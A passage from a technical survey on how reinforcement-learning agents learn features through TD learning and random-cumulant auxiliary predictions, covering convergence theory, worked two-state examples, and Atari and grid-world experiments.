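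The stop-gradient normally prevents this. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, explains that a TD update combines the gradient at the current state with the value at the next state, but leaves out the terms that combine the gradient at the next state with the value at the current state. If transitions in both directions are equally common, the missing terms have the same total as those already present. Ollivier proved the result for any smoothly parameterised value function, which includes the product Φw, and Tang and Munos write it out for the features and the head.

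Ollivier's analysis also shows that 2E equals (1 − γ) times the average squared error plus γ times half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next. In the two-state example, 2E is 0.1 for the error (1, 1) and 0.28 for the error (1, −1), which match their decay rates in the table. An error shared by all states therefore adds little to E, and the average squared error can rise for a while as E falls.

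Tang and Munos do not establish whether E reaches its lowest possible value. Under the coupled equations with a single head, training can stop only if the predictions are exact, or if w is zero and every feature is orthogonal to the reward in the D-weighted inner product. If there is no reward, w = 0 satisfies both conditions whatever the features are. The theorem is therefore about predictions and does not guarantee that the features become useful for anything else.

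### What fails without reversibility

Reversibility is a strong assumption because it requires that the agent can undo every move with some probability, which rules out falling off a ledge or losing a life in a video game. Ollivier adds that it depends on the environment as well as the policy. The assumption about the data matters too, since the feature (1, 3) in the earlier example diverged on unbalanced data even though P was reversible. Deep agents that train on stored experience often violate the data assumption.

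Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) explain in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* that if A is not symmetric, TD learning is not gradient descent on E or any other function. E may then rise. Tang and Munos simulated the coupled equations in 100 random environments, most of which were probably not reversible. The error tended to fall, though not always steadily, and it fell faster when the head learned ten times as fast as the features. This suggests that the theorem describes typical behaviour even when its assumptions don't hold, but random environments are not designed to be difficult.

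TD learning can even diverge. In an example with three states and no reward, the value function has one parameter and traces a spiral as that parameter changes. TD learning follows the spiral outwards forever, even though the correct prediction is zero. Brandfonbrener and Bruna extended the example to every environment in which A has a non-real eigenvalue. For each of these, some value function makes TD learning diverge from any starting point. In their simulations of the three-state case, adding enough reverse transitions or using 3-step returns restored convergence.

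They describe these value functions as somewhat pathological, and Φw is not one of them. Doubling both Φ and w multiplies the prediction by four, and Brandfonbrener and Bruna proved that for functions that scale this way, the estimate keeps returning to a bounded region. In the two-state example, however, that region has a root-mean-square radius of 7.07 over the states, while the true value function has a size of 5.31, so the guarantee is little better than predicting zero everywhere.

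A second theorem in the paper guarantees convergence to the true values in nearly reversible environments, but only if the matrix that multiplies δ never stretches some directions much more than others. When the value estimate is Φw and Φ and w have equal learning rates, this matrix is proportional to ‖w‖²I + ΦΦᵀ. If there are fewer features than states, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch grows without limit as w approaches zero with Φ held fixed, so the theorem does not apply.

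For networks with a very wide hidden layer, *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020) gives a stronger result, which Tang and Munos summarise as convergence to features with nearly the lowest possible prediction error. For narrow representations, the features may not even converge. In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) trained two features on several predictions at once in an environment that cycles through three states in a fixed order, and the span of the features kept rotating instead of converging.

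## Predicting the value of random rewards

With a single head and no reward, an agent's features may stop changing before they become useful. One remedy is to invent rewards. Before training, the designer draws M random reward functions r¹, …, r^M, called random cumulants, each of which assigns a number to every state. The designer also attaches M extra heads to the encoder, with weights w¹, …, w^M. After each move, head m takes an ordinary TD step with r^m in place of the real reward, so it learns to predict the value of r^m under the agent's policy. This step updates the encoder and, usually, the head.

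The agent never tries to collect these rewards. The value function of any reward depends on how the states are connected, so predicting it gives the encoder a training signal even when the real reward is always zero.

### The limit of infinitely many heads

Lyle and Rowland worked out which features result as M grows without limit. They draw each head weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/M and then hold all the heads fixed, so that only the encoder learns, at rate 1. There is no main head. Adding up the feature equation from the previous section over all the heads gives

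∂_t Φ = −(I − γP)Φ [Σ_m w^m(w^m)ᵀ] + Σ_m r^m(w^m)ᵀ

As M grows, the first sum approaches the identity matrix. Each diagonal entry adds up M squared weights that average 1/M, so it approaches 1, while each off-diagonal entry adds up products of independent weights, which cancel, so it approaches 0. The second sum approaches a random matrix Z. Each of its entries adds up M small independent random numbers, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal one. The columns of Z are independent of one another, and each has the same covariance matrix, Σ, as the cumulants.

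The equation is now linear, ∂_t Φ = −(I − γP)Φ + Z. If Ψ = (I − γP)^-1 is the successor representation, the solution is

Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP))(Φ_0 − ΨZ) + ΨZ

The features converge to ΨZ. Each column of Z is a random reward, so each feature converges to the value function of a random reward, with covariance ΨΣΨᵀ. If Σ = I, the features vary most along the leading left singular vectors of Ψ (the u vectors in the earlier notation). The eigenvectors of P control how the features approach this limit, since the remaining distance shrinks in the same way as the TD error in the table.

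If all M heads instead predict the same real reward R, the second sum approaches Rεᵀ, where ε holds K independent standard normal numbers, and the features converge to V^π εᵀ. Every feature is then a multiple of the true value function, so the K features span only one direction. If R is zero, the features shrink to zero. Lyle and Rowland proved that the span of the shrinking features approaches that of the K leading eigenvectors. However, the features become too small to be very useful. In the two-state example, only 0.7% of the pattern (1, 1) and less than a millionth of the pattern (1, −1) remain at t = 50.

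So adding heads does not prevent collapse when there is no reward, but giving those heads different, non-zero rewards does. The result also depends on the scaling. Lyle and Rowland consider a second version for identical heads, with weights of variance 1 and an encoder learning rate of 1/M. The first sum still approaches the identity, but the reward term averages out to zero, so the features vanish even if the real reward is non-zero. The same averaging would cancel random cumulants unless their size grew in proportion to √M.

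### What the features look like with two states

In the two-state example with Σ = I, Ψ again multiplies the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) by 10 and 3.57, so each feature has a variance of 100 along the first direction and about 12.8 along the second. About 89% of the variance therefore lies along the constant direction, (1, 1). Each feature has a standard deviation of 7.5 in either state, and its values in A and B have a correlation of 0.77.

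A single feature is random, so although (1, 1) dominates on average, the feature is closer to (1, −1) in about 22% of draws. Infinitely many heads do not remove this randomness, because with fixed heads each feature is one random mixture of all the cumulants' value functions. In a larger environment, the K features tend to align with the leading singular vectors, but they do not span exactly the same subspace as the first K.

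The large share of the constant direction is also only partly helpful. A constant feature helps predict the overall level of the values, but it contributes nothing to the differences between states, which an agent needs to choose between actions.

### Choosing the distribution of the rewards

The designer can change these proportions through Σ. Different rewards can have the same effect, because only their covariance matters in the limit. For example, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that a reward placed on one randomly chosen state-action pair has the same covariance as independent Gaussian noise, if both are scaled according to how often each pair occurs in the data. With enough heads, an agent could therefore predict how soon it will reach many random goals and learn features with the same distribution as it would from Gaussian noise rewards.

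The cumulants that Lyle and Rowland used in their Atari experiments do not have covariance Σ = I. Their deep agent learns from images and cannot draw a separate number for every state, so they used a second network with random, untrained weights to turn each image into M numbers f(x). The cumulants for a move from x to x′ are the differences f(x′) − f(x), multiplied by 100. The expected difference in each state is (P − I)f, and because P leaves constant vectors unchanged, P − I removes the constant part of f. In the two-state example, the constant direction would fall from 89% of the variance to none, and every feature would be a multiple of (1, −1). Using differences may well be better for an agent that has to compare states.

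Lyle and Rowland showed that ΨΣΨᵀ is also the covariance of the value function for someone who knows P and believes the reward is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ. Choosing Σ therefore amounts to a guess about the real reward.

### Why many policies can act like one

It might seem that heads could also differ in the policy or the discount factor instead of the reward. Lyle and Rowland found that, in the same limit, this adds surprisingly little. Suppose that the heads are divided equally among L policies with transition matrices P_1, …, P_L. For each group, the sum of w^m(w^m)ᵀ approaches I/L, so the features follow

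∂_t Φ = −(1/L) Σ_i (I − γP_i)Φ + reward terms = −(I − γP̄)Φ + reward terms

where P̄ is the average of the transition matrices. The policies affect this part of the equation only through their average. If each head gets a random deterministic policy, the features develop as if every head were predicting the values of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random.

In the two-state example with a reward of 1 in A, suppose half the heads predict the values of always staying and the other half those of always switching, to teach the encoder about both policies. The true values are (10, 0) for staying and (5.26, 4.74) for switching. The average policy stays or switches with equal probability and has the values (5.5, 4.5), so every feature becomes a multiple of (5.5, 4.5). The best prediction from such features for the policy of always staying is about (6.0, 4.9), far from the true (10,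 0).

Discount factors average in the same way. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is about two steps for heads with γ = 0.5 and about a hundred for heads with γ = 0.99. Together they act like heads with γ = 0.745, whose horizon is about four steps.

Lyle explains that the heads all act on the same features, so each feature has to fit the mean of the heads' targets. The exception is when the expected reward depends on the action. Each policy then has its own reward term with its own random weights, and these terms do not merge into one. Random cumulants avoid the problem for the same reason.

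As a remedy, Lyle and Rowland propose starting the heads for different policies in orthogonal subspaces. In the simplest version, with two features, the heads for staying use only the first feature and the heads for switching use only the second. Each feature then follows its own equation, and the two settle at multiples of (10, 0) and (5.26, 4.74), which together can express any value function in this example. The drawback is that each policy gets only a share of the features. The averaging result also relies on fixed heads, and a head that learns could come to rely less on features that suit it badly.

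### When the heads are always up to date

Fixed heads make the equations solvable, but most agents train their heads. Tang and Munos analysed the opposite extreme, in which the heads learn so much faster than the encoder that they always have the best TD weights for the current features. The remaining TD errors are then orthogonal to every feature. The encoder's update is computed from those errors, so it is also orthogonal to the features, and ΦᵀΦ never changes. The features can rotate but cannot shrink or become copies of one another. Without any reward, the best weights are zero and the features do not move.

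With random rewards, they turn in a useful direction. Tang and Munos assume that P is symmetric and that there are enough independent rewards for their matrix of average products to be proportional to the identity. They proved that the quantity

Tr(ΦᵀΨΦ)

never decreases. (Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.) For orthonormal features, it is largest when they span the K leading eigenvectors of P. In the two-state example, a single feature of length 1 gives 3.57 along (1, −1) and 10 along (1, 1), and it turns towards (1, 1) from every starting point except (1, −1) itself. Heads that are up to date therefore remove the randomness that remained with fixed heads.

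The number of rewards can be fairly small. In 100 random environments with 30 states and two features, eight random rewards brought the median of this quantity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum for symmetric environments. Most of these environments were not symmetric, so the increase was not always steady. When heads learn at an ordinary speed, neither extreme applies exactly, and in simulations the features can differ considerably from the fixed-head theorem's predictions.

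### The learning rule changes the features

If P is not symmetric, its eigenvectors differ from the singular vectors of Ψ, and the agent's learning rule determines which of them it finds. Le Lan and colleagues compare three learning rules in their work on bootstrapped representations. They collect the cumulants as the columns of a matrix G and the head weights in a matrix W, and again assume that the heads are always up to date.

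- Monte Carlo training fits the predictions ΦW to the true values ΨG. The best K features for this are the leading left singular vectors of ΨG.
- Residual-gradient training uses the TD error without the stop-gradient. It makes (I − γP)ΦW as close as possible to G. The best features are the leading left singular vectors of G, multiplied by Ψ.
- TD training keeps the stop-gradient. With equal data from every state, its features can come to rest only when they span an invariant subspace of ΨGGᵀ. If G = I, which means one cumulant per state, this is an invariant subspace of P.

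The two-state variant in which B leads back to A half the time shows the difference. Its leading eigenvector is (1, 1), while the leading left singular vector of Ψ is (1, 0.87). With one feature, G = I and equal data from both states, the results are:

| Learning rule | Features learned in general | Feature in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | leading left singular vectors of ΨG | (1, 0.87) |
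| Residual gradient | Ψ times the leading left singular vectors of G | any feature |
| TD | invariant subspace of ΨGGᵀ | (1, 1) |

The residual-gradient loss measures errors in the reward instead of the value, so it lacks the multiplication by Ψ that makes slowly fading patterns large. With G = I, all patterns are equally large in the reward, so every set of K independent features gives the same minimum loss.

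For TD, Le Lan and colleagues proved that if P has a full set of real eigenvectors and G = I, any span of K eigenvectors that leaves out one of the K leading ones is unstable, so a small disturbance can push the features away from it. This suggests that TD reaches the leading eigenvectors but does not prove it, so the result is weaker than the table might suggest. In 30 random environments with 50 states, TD found the leading eigenvectors and Monte Carlo training found the singular vectors, and the two agreed when P was symmetric. Self-prediction finds the same eigenvectors as TD under similar assumptions.

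Neither set of features is always better. If the agent later fits its main value function to complete returns, the singular vectors of Ψ give the lowest average error over unknown rewards. If it uses TD, neither set is optimal in general. In a four-state room with one feature, Le Lan and colleagues found that the eigenvector did better with TD as the leading left and right singular vectors of Ψ moved further apart. In the two-state variant, however, the singular vector is slightly better even with TD. Its average squared error is 33.1 for rewards of unit variance, compared with 34.1 for the eigenvector.

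### Features that rotate for ever

These results also explain why the features kept rotating in the three-state cycle that Le Lan and colleagues studied. The agent moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The transition matrix shifts the entries of a vector by one place:

P(a, b, c) = (b, c, a)

P leaves the constant vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. The vectors whose entries sum to zero form a plane, which P rotates by 120°. For example, (1, −1, 0) becomes (−1, 0, 1), then (0, 1, −1), then (1, −1, 0) again. No vector in the plane keeps its direction, so (1, 1, 1) is the only real eigenvector, up to scaling.

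When the agent has two features and one cumulant per state, the only two-dimensional invariant subspace is the zero-sum plane. This plane leaves out the constant vector, the pattern that fades most slowly, and any trace of that vector in the features drives TD away from the plane. The features then span the constant vector and one vector v from the plane. However, the TD targets involve the value of v at the next step, which is v turned by 120°. Part of the turned vector lies outside the features' span, so the encoder moves v in that direction. As v turns, its next-step value turns too, so the gap between them stays the same size.

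For γ = 0.9 and heads that are always up to date, the equations imply that the span rotates at a constant 0.37 radians per unit of training time, returning to its starting position about every 8.5 units and never stopping. Monte Carlo training, however, can stop at any span that contains the constant vector. The singular values of Ψ are 10, 0.61 and 0.61, and because the two smaller ones are equal, all such spans are equally good.

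The rotation may do less harm than it seems to. Le Lan and colleagues proved that, averaged over random rewards, all the rotated features are equally good for learning the main value function by TD, because the head's weights can turn with them. But an agent has one particular reward, and for that reward the error does change as the features turn. For example, if state 1 gives a reward of 1 and the other states give none, the true values are 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. The total squared error then varies between 0 and 0.32 during the rotation, while predicting the mean value in every state would give an error of 0.25. So at some points in the rotation, the second feature makes the predictions worse. A head that lagged behind the rotation would add further error.

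### When random rewards are a good choice

Random cumulants are easiest to justify when the real reward is rare or still unknown, because it is then hard to find a better assumption than one that treats all states alike.

That assumption becomes less attractive once the agent has useful information about the reward. Lyle and Rowland tested this on a chain of 30 states with a reward of 2 at the left end and 1 at the right. They improved the policy step by step and measured how well four features computed from one policy could express the value functions of the others. The singular vectors of Ψ, which correspond to random cumulants, generally did better than the eigenvectors of P or random features. But when they added the current policy's value function as a fifth feature, the eigenvectors expressed the next policy's values better than the singular vectors did. Lyle concludes that objectives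 based only on the transitions may be a poor choice for representing the value functions that matter to the agent.

*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) makes a similar point about the successor representation, which does not depend on the reward. It studies an alternative, the default representation, which takes into account the rewards as well as the transitions. The default representation performed better than the successor representation in several of the settings tested, which included exploration and transfer to new tasks. The comparison does not directly involve random cumulants, but they have the same limitation, because ΨΣΨᵀ contains no information about the actual reward unless the designer puts it into Σ.

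### How many random rewards are enough

A real agent has a finite number of heads. Le Lan and colleagues derived a bound for Monte Carlo training with M independent Gaussian cumulants. They compare the span of the learned features with that of the K leading left singular vectors of Ψ, and they measure the distance by the sine of the largest angle between the two spans, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if some direction in one is at right angles to the other. If σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … are the singular values of Ψ, the expected distance is at most

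√(K/(M − K − 1)) · σ_(K+1)/σ_K + e√M/(M − K) · √(Σ_(j>K) σ_j²)/σ_K

Both terms go to zero as M grows. To bring the distance below ε, the number of cumulants beyond K has to grow roughly as 1/ε². Because the heads learn in this setting, the features approach the exact singular vectors rather than a random draw.

The bound depends strongly on how fast the singular values fall. Suppose there are 110 states and 10 features, and the 100 singular values after the tenth are all half as large as the tenth. Guaranteeing an expected distance of 0.1 would take about 23,000 cumulants, which is useless in practice because one cumulant per state (G = I) gives the exact answer with 110. If the remaining singular values are only a twentieth of the tenth, about 250 cumulants are enough. This is still more than 110, but the number of states affects the bound only through the sum of the small singular values.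 In an environment with millions of states and only a few slowly fading patterns, a few hundred random cumulants could be enough, far fewer than one per state.

The bound does not cover TD training, and Le Lan and colleagues found that the choice of cumulants affects TD differently from Monte Carlo training. They trained five features in the four-room grid on four kinds of random cumulant: Gaussian vectors, Gaussian vectors scaled to length 1, random orthogonal vectors, and random indicator functions, which are 1 in some states and 0 in the others. Under Monte Carlo training, the indicators did worst overall. Under TD, the plain Gaussian cumulants did worst no matter how many were used, scaling them to length 1 helped, and the indicators often did well. Orthogonal cumulants were the most accurate under both methods once there were enough of them.

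This fits the theory, in which TD features depend on G through ΨGGᵀ. With as many orthogonal unit-length cumulants as states, GGᵀ is exactly the identity. With Gaussian cumulants, GGᵀ only approximates a multiple of the identity, and does so poorly unless M is much larger than the number of states. The plain Gaussian cumulants for which the finite-sample bound holds are therefore a poor choice for the learning rule that most deep agents use.

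### Cumulants fitted to the environment

Random cumulants are spread over all patterns, including those that hardly affect any value function, so a designer who knew the environment would need far fewer. For Monte Carlo training, Le Lan and colleagues proved that the leading right singular vectors of Ψ (the v vectors) are ideal cumulants. In the two-state variant with one feature, the single cumulant (1, 0.27) is enough, because its value function is a multiple of the best feature, (1, 0.87). For TD, the cumulants should be orthonormal and span the leading invariant subspace. In the same example, the right cumulant for TD is (1, 1), which is also the feature TD should learn. The designer would have to know the features in advance, and would then have little reason to learn them.

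Le Lan and colleagues therefore propose cumulants that adapt to the environment during training. They train a second network by contrastive predictive coding, which teaches it to distinguish the observations that really come next from others. States that often follow one another tend to get similar features in this network. An algorithm then clusters the states by these features, and each cluster defines one cumulant that marks its states. The algorithm also tracks how often it uses each cluster and favours the rarely used ones, so that a few clusters do not end up with all the states. Because the clusters depend on which states follow one another, the cumulants reflect the structure of P without anyone having to compute P.

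They compared four kinds of cumulant:

- the exact right singular vectors of Ψ for a policy that acts at random
- Gaussian noise
- indicator functions from a separate network, each trained to be active in 15% of the states
- the adaptive clusters

The tests used two environments that give a reward of 1 at a goal and nothing elsewhere. In Four Rooms, the agent must cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. In Mountain Car, it must drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Mountain Car's positions and speeds are continuous and had to be divided into about 2,000 cells, so its singular vectors were approximate.

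In each case, they first trained a network without any reward, using stored moves of a random policy: 100,000 moves and 40 cumulants in Four Rooms, and 200,000 moves and 80 cumulants in Mountain Car. They then replaced the auxiliary heads with a single head for the action values and trained the whole network on the real reward with DQN for another 100,000 steps. In both environments, the pre-trained networks learned faster than DQN from scratch. The exact singular vectors and the adaptive clusters did best, ahead of the Gaussian noise and the indicators.

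The comparison with DQN from scratch is slightly uneven because the pre-trained networks received 400,000 extra updates on extra data. The comparison between the four cumulants is fairer because all were trained with the same data and number of updates, although the adaptive clusters also needed a second trained network. This comparison supports the claim that cumulants work better when they reflect the transitions. However, both environments are small. The encoder also kept learning from the real reward after pre-training, so the results do not show how much of the pre-trained features remained.

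## Experiments with random prediction targets

The theorems about random cumulants describe a learner with a fixed policy and a separate row of features for every state. Between 2021 and 2023, four teams tried random prediction targets in deep agents, which have neither. All four used Atari games, where the agent sees the screen and receives the game's points as reward. Three built on DQN, Double DQN or A2C, algorithms from 2013 to 2016, so their results do not show how much random targets would add to a strong agent today, such as the 2026 agent of Obando-Ceron and colleagues, which does not use them.

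### Rare and frequent rewards

Lyle and Rowland predicted that random cumulants would do better than ensembles in games where rewards are rare, because they keep the features from collapsing. They tested this with Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating action values, and compared five agents:

- Double DQN alone
- Double DQN with extra heads for random cumulants
- an ensemble, in which many heads each learn the action values for the real reward
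- REM, which trains random mixtures of such heads
- QR-DQN, which predicts the distribution of the return

Four of the games (Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert) give rewards often, and Montezuma's Revenge gives them rarely. Lyle and Rowland also made a sparse-reward version of Pong by hiding the negative rewards. The agent still got a reward when it scored but no signal when its opponent did, so it could not improve by gradually losing fewer points.

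The agent with random cumulants generally did well on the two sparse-reward games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved on games with frequent rewards, where Lyle and Rowland had expected it to do worse, although its learning on Seaquest was unstable. Frequent rewards should already keep the features from collapsing, so random cumulants probably help in some other way as well.

The evidence for the original prediction is thin because it comes from only two games. Lyle and Rowland tried to make sparse versions of the other three by hiding the small, common rewards of up to 10 points in Ms. Pac-Man, 20 in Seaquest and 25 in Q\*bert. No agent performed reasonably well on any of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the change also removed the agent's main incentive to finish a level, because a level ends when the player has eaten all the small pellets, and the hidden rewards were the ones for eating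 them.

The agents differed in more than their features. The ensemble and REM agents chose actions by averaging their heads' outputs, which affects behaviour directly. Lyle and Rowland also tuned more settings for random cumulants than for the ensemble and REM, including the size of the cumulants and the limit on gradient size.

Tang and Munos compared random rewards with a better-tuned baseline. They used DQN on 15 Atari games that it was already known to play reasonably well, with three runs per game. They tried three learning rates for plain DQN and kept the best, 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.00025. Adding random rewards, taken directly from the outputs of untrained networks, only marginally improved on this tuned agent. The small gain is not surprising if random rewards mainly help when the real reward is rare, since DQN can already play these games. But the result also suggests that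 comparisons with an untuned agent can exaggerate the benefit.

Tang and Munos also raised the heads' learning rate to bring the agent closer to their theory, in which the heads are always up to date with the features. This usually made performance worse. They suggest that fast heads remove most of the prediction error themselves, leaving the encoder little to learn from, but they don't resolve the conflict with the theory.

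### Predictions that depend on actions

The value of a random cumulant averages over everything the policy might do, which can hide differences between states. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, using an empty 7 × 7 room. The agent moves at random and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal in the top row. An auxiliary signal called "touch" is 1 whenever a wall blocks the agent's move. Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder only on predictions of touch, then measured how well a separate value module could learn the true values from the encoder's features.

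Predicting the discounted sum of future touches worked poorly. Under a random policy, a cell in the top row and its mirror image in the bottom row lead to the same number of touches on average, so this target does not train the encoder to distinguish them. But their values differ, because only one is near the goal. Predicting touch separately for each of the four actions removes this symmetry, since a wall blocks "up" in the top row and "down" in the bottom row. These four predictions gave a much lower error. With predictions for every sequence of up to three actions, the value estimates became as accurate as those of a network trained directly on the reward.

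Predicting the result of every sequence is feasible in this room, where three steps require 84 predictions. In a game with 18 actions, there are about 11 billion sequences of eight actions. Zheng and colleagues therefore drew a sample of predictions at random:

1. They divided the screen into 16 patches and applied the same random linear function to each. The absolute change in each result from one frame to the next gave 16 signals.
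2. A first layer of 16 heads learned the discounted sum of each signal under the agent's current policy, with γ = 0.95.
3. Eight further layers each had 16 heads per action. If the agent takes the head's action now, the correct prediction is the next value of one randomly chosen signal plus the next value of one randomly chosen prediction from the layer below.

A head in the top layer therefore predicts what will happen over a particular sequence of eight actions. It learns only from steps on which the agent took the first action in that sequence. There are 16 + 128|A| predictions in total, where |A| is the number of actions, which gives 2,320 for a game with 18 actions.

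Zheng and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones on six Atari games, with five runs each, again training the encoder only on the predictions. Removing the actions consistently lowered scores, and predicting only one step ahead gave the worst results in every game. The full design did better than plain discounted sums, the design closest to ordinary random cumulants, in three games, though only slightly in two of them. It did about as well in two games and worse in one. However, the full design used only 16 random signals, while the discounted sums needed a separate one for every head.

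### Learning features without the reward's gradient

Zheng and colleagues then tested the full design on 49 Atari games and 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, again with five runs each. They added auxiliary objectives to A2C, a variant of A3C, and compared random predictions with three hand-designed objectives: UNREAL's pixel control, prediction of the real return under ten discount factors, and CURL. They tested CURL, which trains the encoder to match different crops of the same frames, only on Atari.

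When the reward and the auxiliary loss trained the encoder together, random predictions performed as well as or substantially better than all three alternatives. They slowed training by only 6% because the agent spent most of its time interacting with the game. The number of predictions alone does not seem to explain the advantage. In six games, Zheng and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they increased the number of discount factors to as many as 1,024.

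A stricter test placed a stop-gradient between the encoder and the part of the network that produces the policy and value, so the reward trained that part but not the encoder. On Atari, the agent with random predictions still outperformed ordinary A2C, which uses the reward to train its encoder. In DeepMind Lab, it matched A2C's final performance. None of the hand-designed objectives could replace the reward's gradient in this way on Atari.

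Random targets can therefore produce features that support good control, at least by A2C's standards. But the reward still influenced those features somewhat, because as the policy improved, the agent reached new parts of the game and the first layer of heads had to predict the consequences of the new policy. The reward also trained a hidden layer of 512 units above the encoder, which could recombine the features nonlinearly. The result therefore does not show that a linear head could have used them.

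### Frozen features and a linear head

Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Proto-Value Networks*. They trained an encoder on stored Atari gameplay without using the rewards, and then froze it. An agent then played for reward, learning only a linear head for the action values.

Each of their random targets starts from an untrained network that turns a screen into one number, g(x). The cumulant is 1 if g(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so it marks a random set of states. Without adjustment, the set might contain almost every state or almost none, so an automatic procedure shifts the network's output until the set covers a chosen share of the states. The network then learns the expected discounted time that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random would spend in the set. If ψ_i(x, a) is the prediction for set i, the TD target after a move from x to x′ is

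r_i(x) + γ (1/|A|) Σ_a′ ψ_i(x′, a′)

where r_i is the cumulant. The average over the next actions a′ makes this a prediction about the random policy, whichever policy produced the stored data. With enough random sets, and in a Monte Carlo version, the theory again predicts features that span leading singular vectors. For symmetric environments, these are known as proto-value functions, which gave the method its name.

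The main test covered 46 games. For each game, Farebrother and colleagues trained three encoders on 100 random targets and ran three agents on each encoder. The agents learned from reward for 3.75 million steps, compared with the usual 50 million for DQN. On every aggregate measure, the frozen features beat those from four alternatives: an untrained encoder of the same size, ordinary random cumulants, a self-prediction method called SPR, and imitation of the actions in the stored data. On many games, the agents were also competitive with a fully trained DQN. This comparison is based only on the steps with reward, not the stored gameplay. The encoder was also very large, with tens of millions of parameters.

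Much of the advantage over ordinary random cumulants may come from predicting the value of the random policy instead of the best one. The baseline differed from Farebrother and colleagues' method in two ways. It used real-valued cumulants instead of random sets, and it predicted the value of the best policy for each cumulant. Predicting that value means taking the maximum over next actions in the TD target instead of the average. When Farebrother and colleagues made only this change to their method, its median score fell sharply. They attribute the fall to overestimated values and to stored data that does not cover what the best policy would do.

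Another experiment replaced the random networks with hash functions, which assign each image to a set at random, so changing a single pixel can move an image into a different set. The resulting features were better than those of an untrained encoder but much worse than those from random networks. Hash functions come close to the theory's standard case, in which every state receives an independent reward. Independent rewards cause no problem when each state has its own entry in a table, but an image encoder has to generalise. A random convolutional network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so its targets contain information about which images are alike.

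### More targets do not always help

In theory, adding random cumulants brings the features closer to the leading singular vectors, but deep agents often perform best with fairly few. Tang and Munos got slightly better results with 16 random rewards than with 4, 64 or 256. Farebrother and colleagues point out that Lyle and Rowland's experiments worked best with only one.

They suspected that network size was the limit. On five games, they multiplied the width of the encoder by 1, 2, 4 or 8 and trained it with 0 to 100 targets, with 45 runs for each combination. Wider encoders did better even with few targets, possibly in part because they gave the linear head more features to choose from. At every width, adding some targets was much better than having none. The best number of targets increased with width, from 10 for the double-width encoder to between 50 and 100 for the widest.

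These results support the idea that each target uses up some of the encoder's capacity, but they do not explain why so few targets fill a network with tens of millions of parameters. Farebrother and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest that a network may learn much more from a single target than the theory assumes. That would make sense for a target based on images, because predicting even one random set requires the encoder to recognise many visual patterns and how they change.

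The best number of predictions also depends on how the targets are related. Zheng and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of predictions with a standard-sized encoder, but all of them came from the same 16 signals, and there was a separate hidden layer between the encoder and the heads. When they varied the settings on Breakout, deeper sets of predictions tended to give higher scores.

### Learning which targets to predict

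Random targets don't depend on the main task. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a second network, the question network, to produce the cumulants. The agent makes ten updates on new experience, using both the main loss and the auxiliary loss. The algorithm then calculates how a small change to the question network would have altered the main loss over those ten updates, and changes the network in the direction that would have lowered it. The derivative used for this change is called a meta-gradient because it is computed through the agent's own learning updates.

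Looking several updates ahead was essential. In a grid world where the agent had to collect two objects in the right order, looking only one or two updates ahead produced useless features. Results generally improved as the number of updates increased to 25 but were worse at 50, perhaps because the meta-gradient became too noisy.

Veeriah and colleagues also blocked the reward's gradient from the encoder and compared learned cumulants with those from a question network that kept its random initial weights. They ran each agent three times. In two grid worlds, the learned cumulants led to optimal policies and the random ones to notably worse policies. In three Atari games, the agent with learned cumulants eventually scored about as high as IMPALA, a strong actor-critic agent of the time, did after 200 million frames. With random cumulants or pixel control, the agent learned almost nothing.

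Differences in setup may explain why random predictions failed in this experiment but succeeded two years later. Veeriah and colleagues used 128 cumulants that did not depend on particular actions, and their policy was a linear function of the features. Zheng and colleagues used many more predictions, signals based on changes in parts of the image, and a hidden layer between the encoder and the policy. Dependence on actions is probably not the main reason for the different results, since plain discounted sums did nearly as well or better in five of Zheng and colleagues' six games. The 2019 experiment shows that learned cumulants can beat one kind of random cumulant, but not whether they would beat a well-designed random set.

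When the reward also trained the encoder, the advantage of learned cumulants was less consistent. Veeriah and colleagues tested 57 Atari games and chose the ten where pixel control had helped most. Compared with plain IMPALA, learned cumulants gave large gains on six games, small gains on two and losses on two. This experiment did not include random cumulants.

Meta-gradients also require a lot of computation, and researchers have tried to choose targets without them. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* searches for useful targets by trial and error. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (Goldfeder, So and Lipson, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the targets, though for an image classifier instead of a game-playing agent. An agent gives each training image an extra label, which the classifier must predict along with the real one. After each batch,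 the agent's reward is higher if the classifier's loss on the real labels of other images is lower. On a task with 20 image categories, accuracy rose from 71.9% without extra labels to 76.2% with the agent's labels. Human-made extra labels gave 75.5%, and labels learned by a meta-gradient method gave 76.0%.

Goldfeder and colleagues did not test random labels, so their result does not show whether learning the labels was worth the effort. Their method alternates between training the labelling agent for one epoch and training the classifier for one epoch. The labelling epoch includes classifier training that the method then discards, so the method takes much more computation than training the classifier alone.

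None of these experiments compares learned and random targets under equal compute. The meta-gradient method differentiates through ten updates, which takes additional computation and requires storing a copy of the agent's parameters for each one. A fair test would give the agent with random targets the same resources, for example by making its encoder larger. Farebrother and colleagues found that larger encoders learned better features from random targets, so the extra resources could narrow or close the gap.

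## Predicting one's own future features

Random cumulants come from outside the encoder. Self-prediction needs no outside source, because the encoder's own features serve as the targets. After a move from x to x′, a predictor turns the current features φ(x) into a guess at the next ones, and training reduces the loss

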